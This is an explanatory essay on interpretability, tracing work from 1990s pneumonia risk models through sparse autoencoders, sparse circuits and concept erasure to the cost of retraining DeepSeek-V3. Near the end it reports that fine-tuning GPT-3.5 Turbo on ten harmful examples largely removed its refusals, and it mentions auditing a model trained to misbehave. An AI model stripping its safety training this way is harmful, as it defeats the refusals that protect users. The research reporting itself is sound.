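The rule learner's output was easy to read. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the example that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 is at low risk. One night, as Caruana (2017) recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. (The rule probably came from the larger set, since the final rules for the smaller one do not mention asthma.)

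The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

A model trained on such records learns an average over the treatments that patients received:

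P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, treatment) × P(treatment | asthma)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of asthmatic patients get intensive treatment, and that 6 per cent of those treated and 30 per cent of the others die. Their average death rate is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 30 = 7.2 per cent, well below the 11 per cent for all patients. A doctor considering sending an asthmatic patient home needs the 30 per cent figure, but the model predicts 7.2. If doctors acted on that prediction, fewer asthmatic patients would get the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

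In their 1997 study, Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption that fails here, which is that anyone very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They had to assume this because their records covered only hospital patients. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have provided better data, but they considered this unethical.

Testing the network on held-back patients could not expose the problem, because the same hospitals had treated those patients in the same way. A model that had learned the asthma pattern would score better on the test. It would also be the right model for some purposes, and Caruana points out that an insurer predicting how many patients will die should take the pattern into account.

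### Why the researchers rejected the network

A less accurate program had learned the asthma pattern from the same kind of data, so the researchers inferred that the network must have learned it too, though nobody had found it in the network itself. They knew they could repair the network by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, removing the asthma input, or relabeling every asthmatic patient as having died, though relabeling would confuse needing care with dying.

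All three repairs required retraining, but that was not the obstacle, since training the network on the larger set took only about 24 hours on one workstation. Caruana and colleagues say that the team rejected the network because they could not tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, the network might have learned to send them home. Full retraining could not remove such an error unless somebody first knew which data to change.

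Later work on the larger set suggests they were right to worry. In a more readable model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana adds heart disease. The rule learner had not produced the rules about chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes the old network had learned these patterns too, but this is again an inference from the data. In a later interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, he said that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for its intended use. He gave examples but no systematic count.

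The researchers could have tested the network without reading it, by switching asthma on and off in each patient's record and comparing the two predictions. Doing this for all 46 findings would have been quick, and might well have exposed the chest pain pattern. But in a network the effect of one finding can depend on the others, and there are 1,035 pairs of findings and 15,180 groups of three. Some errors may also appear only at certain ages or blood readings. Such tests work well for checking a suspected error, but they cannot rule out others.

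### One-step repairs

The rule learner and the logistic regression had both learned the asthma pattern, but both were easy to correct. Someone could delete the asthma rule. In logistic regression, the predicted probability of death p comes from a sum,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is a finding and each β is its weight. The weight for asthma was negative, so a doctor could set it to zero, or to a positive number if asthma should raise the risk.

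Deleting a rule was complicated by the size of the rule sets, which contained 204 rules on average for the larger dataset. When rules conflicted, the program added up the strengths of those on each side, so deleting one could change the result for patients whom other rules also covered. Deleting a rule that favours "low risk" is a change in the safer direction, because it can only move patients towards "high risk", which was also the program's default.

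A programmer could also have easily made some repairs to the network, such as setting the asthma input to "no" for every patient, which would have removed that input's direct effect. Making asthma raise the risk by a chosen amount is much harder, because the input affects the prediction through eight hidden units, and its effect on each depends on where the patient's other findings have placed that unit on its S-shaped curve. The 1997 study had already listed this as a weakness of networks, noting that it is difficult to add medical expertise that the training data do not contain.

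### Translating a network into rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tried to make trained networks easier to read by using a program to simplify their weights and translate them into rules. Their method treats every unit as either on or off, groups similar incoming weights, and replaces each weight with its group's average. In one example, a unit has three incoming weights of about 6.1 and four of about 1.1. Suppose it switches on when its total input exceeds 11. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, while two strong inputs add up to 12.2. The weak inputs therefore never matter, and the unit follows the rule "on if at least two of the three strong inputs are on".

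They tested the method on two problems of recognising sites in DNA. Their networks were easier to translate than most because they had started out as sets of rules, so the hidden units already had names. On the training examples, the extracted rules agreed with the networks 93 per cent of the time on one problem and 99 per cent on the other. But on examples that the networks got wrong, agreement was only 31 and 10 per cent. A hospital looking for a network's mistakes would want the rules to match the network in those cases.

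On one of the problems, the rules were slightly more accurate than the network, probably because simplifying removed weights that had fitted noise in the training data. That difference makes the rules a better model of DNA but a less faithful description of the network.

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik developed TREPAN, a method that works on any network because it ignores the weights. It produces a decision tree, a chart of questions that sorts each case down branches to an answer. The program first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers. It then picks the question that best separates the cases by the network's answers. Few real cases reach the lower branches, so the program generates more that would reach them and runs them through the network. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

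To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN calculates

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at that branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch with 40 per cent of cases and 90 per cent fidelity has a priority of 0.04. One with 10 per cent of cases and 50 per cent fidelity has a priority of 0.05, so the program extends it first.

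On a heart disease dataset, the network was 84.5 per cent accurate, TREPAN's tree 81.8 per cent, and a tree trained directly on the data 71.0 per cent. TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 94.1 per cent of test patients. Across four datasets, agreement ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 per cent, and the trees averaged between 9 and 12 questions.

These are good results for such small trees, but a fidelity of 94.1 per cent means the tree and the network disagree about roughly one patient in 17. The method is also likely to miss rare groups. With the settings Craven and Shavlik used, it stops dividing a branch once it is confident that at least 95 per cent of the cases there get the same answer from the network. If pregnant women made up 2 per cent of a branch, the network could give them all a different answer without the tree showing it. Stricter settings would catch more exceptions, but the tree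 would need extra questions for each one. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 questions because describing some networks closely may take a very large tree.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a general version of this objection in 2019. A simplified explanation that always agreed with the original model would be equivalent to it, so an explanation that differs must be wrong in some cases. She argued that people should use a model they can read in the first place for high-stakes decisions.

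### Training a readable model from the start

Caruana and colleagues took this approach when they returned to the 14,199 patients. They used a generalized additive model, which replaces each fixed weight in logistic regression with a curve, and added terms for pairs of findings:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For pneumonia, E[y] is the probability of death p, and g(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), as in logistic regression. Each fⱼ can be drawn as a graph of how one finding raises or lowers the risk score, and each fᵢⱼ as a coloured map for a pair of findings. Training builds the curves from many small decision trees. The finished model had 46 single terms and 10 pair terms, which the program chose from the 1,035 possible pairs.

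A doctor can read a prediction by adding up the terms. An average risk of 10 per cent corresponds to a score of about −2.2. For an 86-year-old whose other terms are all zero, age adds about 0.35, which raises the score to about −1.85 and the risk to about 14 per cent.

The additive model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two harder-to-read methods that combine many decision trees. Caruana says it is as accurate as the best of the old networks. Part of the gain over logistic regression came from the flexible curves. The model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when the researchers replaced the exact values for age and other measurements with the medical experts' ranges.

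The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, because the data show that pattern. To correct this, someone can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the model's predictions up or down overall. If the graph is redrawn, a doctor has to estimate the right height, because the records do not show what happens to asthmatic patients who are sent home.

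The graphs also revealed a problem in the records. The heart rate graph had a strange shape, and when the researchers investigated, they found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. The database had stored every normal or missing rate as zero. Jumps in risk at about age 67 and again at about 86 were harder to explain. They might reflect retirement, doctors treating very old patients differently, or chance. A readable model lets researchers notice such patterns, but they need other evidence to explain them.

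### When several findings carry the same information

Editing one graph works best if the unwanted pattern appears only there. Suppose asthma and wheezing usually occur together, and a score of −0.4 fits the data for patients with both. Training might assign the full −0.4 to asthma, or −0.2 to each condition. In the second case, deleting the asthma graph would leave half the error, and a doctor would have to notice the wheezing graph too. Distributed representations have the same problem on a larger scale, because they spread the same knowledge over many weights.

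Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing a finding and retraining can change the graphs for the others. This is probably why Caruana says that removing asthma from the data would not solve the problem, since the retrained model could learn much of the same pattern from related findings. He recommends keeping the finding during training, so that the model can attach the pattern to it, and editing the model afterwards.

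Size also makes a model harder to read. The same researchers trained an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 findings about each of 195,901 patients. They could explain a prediction by listing the terms that contributed most to it, and they showed the top six for each of three patients. Such a list helps a doctor treating that patient, but it is a poor way to find an unsuspected error that affects a small group, the kind of error the pneumonia researchers had wanted to rule out.

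Peek (2018), in *Transparency and interpretability of clinical prediction models*, summarises a broader criticism by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who argued that "interpretability" has no agreed formal meaning and that researchers often claim it without defining it. In the readmission model, for example, a person can read any single term and check the arithmetic of any prediction, but cannot hold the whole model in mind.

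### Does readability cost accuracy?

Caruana and colleagues began from the common view that a readable model must often sacrifice some accuracy. Rudin called it a myth that this trade-off is always necessary, particularly for tables of meaningful measurements. The pneumonia results mostly support her. On the larger set, all eight of the 1990s models, including the rules and logistic regression, had error rates within one percentage point of each other when predicting which patients would survive. The additive model later did at least as well as methods that were much harder to read. On the readmission data, its AUC was 0.783, within 0.001 of the best of those methods, while logistic regression scored 0.752.

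However, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The 1997 study calculated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and another of its models would take at least 27,000 patients, and in some cases more than two million. Small differences can also matter when a disease is common. The 2005 study estimated that lowering the admission rate for emergency-department pneumonia patients by one percentage point would save American healthcare about $89 million a year. Even so, a hospital whose data is a table of medical findings has little reason to accept an unreadable model before trying a readable one.

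Additive models don't suit images and language, because a single pixel or word means little on its own. A graph of how the brightness of one pixel in a chest X-ray affects the risk of death would be useless, since that pixel might show a rib in one patient and fluid in another. The meaning lies in the arrangement of thousands of pixels, which terms for single pixels and pairs cannot capture. The pneumonia models avoided this difficulty because people had already turned each X-ray into findings such as "lung collapse: yes". In language, a word's meaning also depends on the words around it.

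In his interview, Caruana mentioned the idea of requiring readable models in healthcare, but only for tabular data. No additive model comes close to a large neural network at writing text or recognising objects in photographs. For these tasks, people have to train a neural network first, and anyone who wants to read it must then look for recognisable concepts in what it has learned.

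## Claude 3 Sonnet: looking for readable concepts in a large model

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic searched for such concepts in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized language model that the company had released to the public. They found millions of candidate concepts, most of which did not match any single unit in the model.

### Units with several meanings

Some units in image-recognition networks are easy to label. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions units that respond to curves. Easily labeled units seem to be rare in large language models, where a unit is more often polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, so its activation alone does not show which is present.

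The superposition hypothesis may explain this. It treats a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, which is a pattern across many units that grows stronger as the concept becomes more prominent. A layer of 1,000 units can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units, so a network can store far more features than it has units if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because one active feature makes others look slightly active. The interference is low when most features are off most of the time, which seems to be true of language. For example, few words in a typical text have anything to do with music.

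### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training really produces superposition, using networks small enough to draw. Each network had to squeeze a list of feature values x through a smaller number of hidden units h and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The list b holds an adjustable offset for each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The error is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

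Suppose there are two hidden units and three features, all equally important and rarely active. The best arrangement points the three directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only A is on, with a value of 1, the hidden activations are (1, 0). With b at zero, the outputs before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which match the input. If A and B are both on, the hidden activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three are on, they cancel out and all three outputs are 0.

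How well this works depends on how often features are on at the same time. Suppose there are three features, each independently on 5 per cent of the time. When at least one is on, the chance that more than one is on is about 5 per cent. If each is on half the time, that chance rises to 57 per cent.

The example also shows why single units are hard to read. The first hidden unit goes up for A and down for B or C, so a person who watches only that unit cannot tell B from C. The network still represents all three features separately, but only as directions across both units.

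In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two hidden units. When the features were usually on, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was off 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had hidden units.

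These results show that superposition can happen in networks with too few units for their task. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. They also had trouble defining a feature, and leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit", which they admitted was slightly circular. Researchers who look for features in a real model therefore have no known set of correct features to check their findings against.

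### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, reading a model means finding a set of directions so that every list of activations is roughly a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns such a set. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that Anthropic used on Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet's weights stayed the same throughout.

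The input x is the list of activations for one token halfway through the model. They chose the middle because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation:

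x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

over a large number of tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature and so pushes most activations to zero. It includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

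The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. In the triangle example, for the input (1, 0), the loss from feature A alone is (1 − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder gives 0.9 when the true value is 1. Templeton and colleagues believed that this shrinkage significantly harmed their results.

A worse problem arises with the input (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can rebuild it as A plus B, with a penalty of 2λ, or learn a new feature that points at (0.5, 0.87), with a penalty of only λ. If A and B often occur together, training may favour the combined feature, even though the network stored two separate ones. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

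After training, each feature is numbered but unlabeled. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues then checked labels by asking Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activating passages matched each description. For the four features tested this way, passages with strong activations matched the label well, while weaker activations were less specific. In a separate test, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random units and used them to predict activations on new text, and the features were significantly easier to predict than the units.

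These tests show that when a feature is active, the concept is usually present. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the feature is active every time the concept is present. Someone who wants to use a feature to flag dangerous requests would need to know both.

### Forcing features on

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. An average of fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature in the largest autoencoder responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

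Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same typo in English prose. It also responded to other mistakes, such as dividing by zero.

To test whether such features affect what the model writes, the researchers clamped them, which means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value c while the model runs. This amounts to changing the model's activations by

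(c − fᵢ) dᵢ

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Clamping the code error feature high made the model produce an error message for correct code, and clamping it to a negative value made the model predict the output of faulty code as if it had no mistake. A third feature represented addition. With it clamped high, the model evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2, answered 3, and explained that the function returns the sum.

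This is fairly strong evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose them using only text that activated the features, then tested them on prompts that did not. But the model never activates a feature at ten times its normal maximum on its own, so the test shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, not whether the model normally uses it that way.

Switching a feature off is a better test of its normal role. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and set each active feature to zero in turn. A feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness did the most to make "sad" more likely than "happy".

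### What the autoencoders missed

The reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working features.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. Finding every feature in the model with their method would probably take much more computing than was used to train it.

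The autoencoder can represent a concept without having a separate feature for it. For example, it could represent New York City by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for New York State. Still, rare concepts are the hardest to find, and the pneumonia researchers had worried most about errors that affect small groups.

The size of the autoencoder also affects how finely it divides a concept into features. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. None of these numbers is obviously right.

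Even at a fixed size, the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

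Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging account of this result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that recurring features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features have little effect individually, and many respond to rare surface details of the text. They seem to reflect real structure that is divided differently in each run, as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. A researcher could therefore train several autoencoders and mainly trust the features that recur, though this multiplies the computation required.

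The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still lists inactive features, duplicates, splitting and instability between runs among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues also write that it is unclear whether current methods for studying a network's inner workings are good enough to deal with the most serious safety failures.

### Tracing a computation across layers

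A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Templeton and colleagues used the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To complete it, a model has to work out where Bryant played, which state that is in, and what the state's capital is. Tracing these steps requires features from many layers and a way to measure how one feature affects the next.

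In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs for this. They replaced the small network in each layer with a substitute that computes nearly the same output through sparse features. For a given prompt, a program then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the strongest links as a graph.

Such a graph covers one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* why it is hard to describe the whole model. When features overlap, the weights contain links between them that serve no purpose. In the triangle example, multiplying out the weights gives a link of −0.5 from A to B, although the two concepts may be unrelated. On a single prompt, most features are off, so most of these accidental links have no effect. Someone describing the whole model has to separate them from the links that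 matter.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods relying on such substitutes become readable by hiding complex calculations that researchers only partly understand. The resulting diagrams may therefore reflect how researchers chose to simplify the model as well as the model itself. The rules Towell and Shavlik extracted had a similar weakness, since they described the networks least accurately where the networks were wrong.

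### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided substitutes by training transformers that are easier to read. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

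The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of units and connections that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

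One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early in the model, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections, but its main parts have 41 in total, so the explanation does not cover everything those parts do.

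Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average and predicted that the model would then close the list wrongly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake is more impressive than explaining an answer the model has already given. A hospital would want to find a network's mistakes this way, before they affect a patient.

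Each of the three circuits the researchers studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They thought such models were unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They had early results from a method that links a sparse model to an existing ordinary model, so that people could study the sparse model instead of the ordinary one.

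Even single weights can be readable in these models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as near verbs like "shouted". To test the rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter, and if the rule covered at most half of the text.

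In two sparse models, 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed repeated tests on new text, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Training can therefore make a network much more readable, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that worked.

### Putting activations into words

A newer approach, described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), fine-tunes a language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Training such an oracle for an 8-billion-weight model took only 10 hours on a single high-end chip, but it is harder to tell whether the answers are right. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might guess the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*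 (2026) cites a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that does not need questions with known answers. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations h into a written explanation z, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the explanation alone. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as the average of

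‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the second copy's reconstruction. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features, so a person can read the result directly. In an automated test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could use these explanations did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

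*From Correlation to Cause* notes that the explanations also make verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not reduce the rate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, explanations become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also add more unsupported details. Chen's modified training method slowed the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built several tests, including one of whether explanations can reveal that a misleading hint influenced a model. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but long training could make some of them worse.

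The cause may be that training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. The two copies learn together, so a false phrase can be useful if the second copy has learned what it signals. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the related point that a good reconstruction does not show that the model under study is sensitive to what the explanation describes. For now, investigators can best use these explanations as leads to check in some other way, for instance by changing the activations and observing the effect.

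### From steering to changing weights

When Anthropic's researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they changed the model's activations but not its weights. This technique, called steering, has to be applied every time the model runs, and without it the model behaves exactly as before. Steering is therefore easy to undo, which is convenient for an experiment but a serious weakness if the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the steering.

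Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to turn features into lasting changes to the weights. Their method, PISCES, edits the small network in each transformer layer, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. The output of that network is

Σ aᵢvᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of hidden unit i and vᵢ is the list of weights leaving it. Since the output is a sum of these weight lists, a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs can also break down the weights themselves into features.

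To erase a concept such as golf, a program first looks for features that make golf-related words more or less likely, and a person checks the selection. The program then measures how strongly each unit's outgoing weights contain those features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit's weights break down into 3 parts golf and 2 parts lawn, and that the highest golf value for any unit is 4. If the cutoff is half the highest value, or 2, the program edits this unit. It changes the golf value from 3 to a negative number, such as −4, leaves the lawn value alone, and converts the result back into weights. It edits only units above the cutoff because each conversion introduces a small error, and too many errors would damage the model.

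The researchers erased 11 concepts, one at a time, from Google's Gemma 2 (about 2 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (about 8 billion). Afterwards, Gemma kept 14.3 per cent of its original accuracy on questions about the erased concept, and Llama kept 7.7 per cent. On questions about similar subjects, Gemma kept 84.1 per cent and Llama 87.6 per cent. On a broad test of general knowledge, Gemma kept 97.2 per cent and Llama 99.4 per cent.

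On Llama, RMU, a rival method that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on the unwanted topic, did about as well as PISCES on all these measures. The methods differed more when the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on text about the erased concept, after removing passages that contained the answers to the test questions. Llama's accuracy then rose to 65.4 per cent of its original level after PISCES, compared with 93.2 per cent after RMU and over 100 per cent after the other methods. Gemma's rose to 51.5 per cent after PISCES.

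PISCES therefore made the knowledge harder to recover but did not fully remove it. The models may have worked out some answers from the new text, as Hinton's family-tree network did with the facts he had held back. But such large gains from text without the answers suggest that much of the old knowledge was still in the weights. A later comparison on eight concepts, in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), also found that PISCES had little advantage in the erasure itself. On open-ended questions about the erased concepts, Llama scored 5.3 per cent after PISCES, 4.8 after RMU and 5.5 after a third method, CRISP. Gemma scored 6.5, 8.2 and 2.5 per cent.

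The edit itself needs less computing than fine-tuning if somebody has already trained the autoencoders. PISCES worked best on concepts for which the autoencoders had found clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, for which the features were poor. It cannot erase a concept that the autoencoders did not capture, and it does not change knowledge stored in the attention parts of the model.

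## DeepSeek-V3: the cost of retraining a model or training it further

Erasing golf from a language model with PISCES takes little computation, but some of the knowledge comes back. Retraining the model from random weights, on text that never mentions golf, would leave no old knowledge to recover. Few developers publish the cost of a full training run, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did so for a language model it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size, the amount of training text and the chip time for each stage of training.

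### Counting the operations

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. In most layers, the small network that processes each token is split into 256 smaller networks, called experts. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that a router picks eight of them to process each token.

A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic in a training run as

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

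where N is the number of active weights and D is the number of tokens. On the way forward, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Back-propagation needs about two more operations per weight to pass error signals down to the layer below, and another two to calculate the weight's own derivative. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule ignores the work that attention does in comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

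Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. This would have taken a single chip about 300 years, but DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips and finished in less than two months.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
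| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Post-training covers the fine-tuning stages that turn a pretrained model, or base model, into an assistant.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not what DeepSeek paid. It also excludes salaries, earlier research, and trial runs on designs and data. In a 2024 study of several well-known models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training runs of released models.

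For full retraining, the narrow figure is closer to the right one, because someone who already has the recipe and wants to repeat the run on slightly different text does not have to pay for the failed experiments. Developing a model like V3 means paying for those as well.

The largest models cost far more to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record cost of a training run over time. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates are very uncertain, and they count a share of the hardware's purchase price, whereas DeepSeek's figure assumes a rental price, so the two can be compared only roughly. If a run cost $300 million, retraining once a week to correct errors would cost more than $15 billion a year. For comparison, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic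 spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure across the whole company in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why the later stages must be repeated

A new pretraining run produces only a new base model. The developer cannot simply copy over the weight changes from the old model's post-training. The new run starts from different random weights, so the old changes would probably be close to noise in the new model. If the new model is a different size, its weights don't correspond one-to-one with the old model's.

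The developer therefore has to repeat the training that makes the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and then test the result again. For V3, this post-training took only 0.2 per cent of the total GPU-hours. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. If that means the cost of pretraining V3, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, over fifty times what V3's post-training took.

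Fine-tuning alone can also weaken a model's safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, largely removed its refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened them too, though less. So a developer who trains a finished model further should at least repeat the safety tests, and may have to repeat some of the safety training.

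### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek released several more models over the following two years and did not train most of them from scratch. By mid-2025 it had released six models with V3's architecture, including R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, and a model that writes formal mathematical proofs. DeepSeek changed the base model in later versions.

| Model | Starting point | Tokens in the new run |
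|---|---|---|
| V3 | Random weights | 14.8 trillion |
| V3.1 | V3 base model | 0.84 trillion |
| V3.2 | Last V3.1 base model | 0.95 trillion |
| V4-Flash, V4-Pro | Random weights (almost certainly) | 32 and 33 trillion |
| V4.1-Flash | Random weights | 45 trillion |

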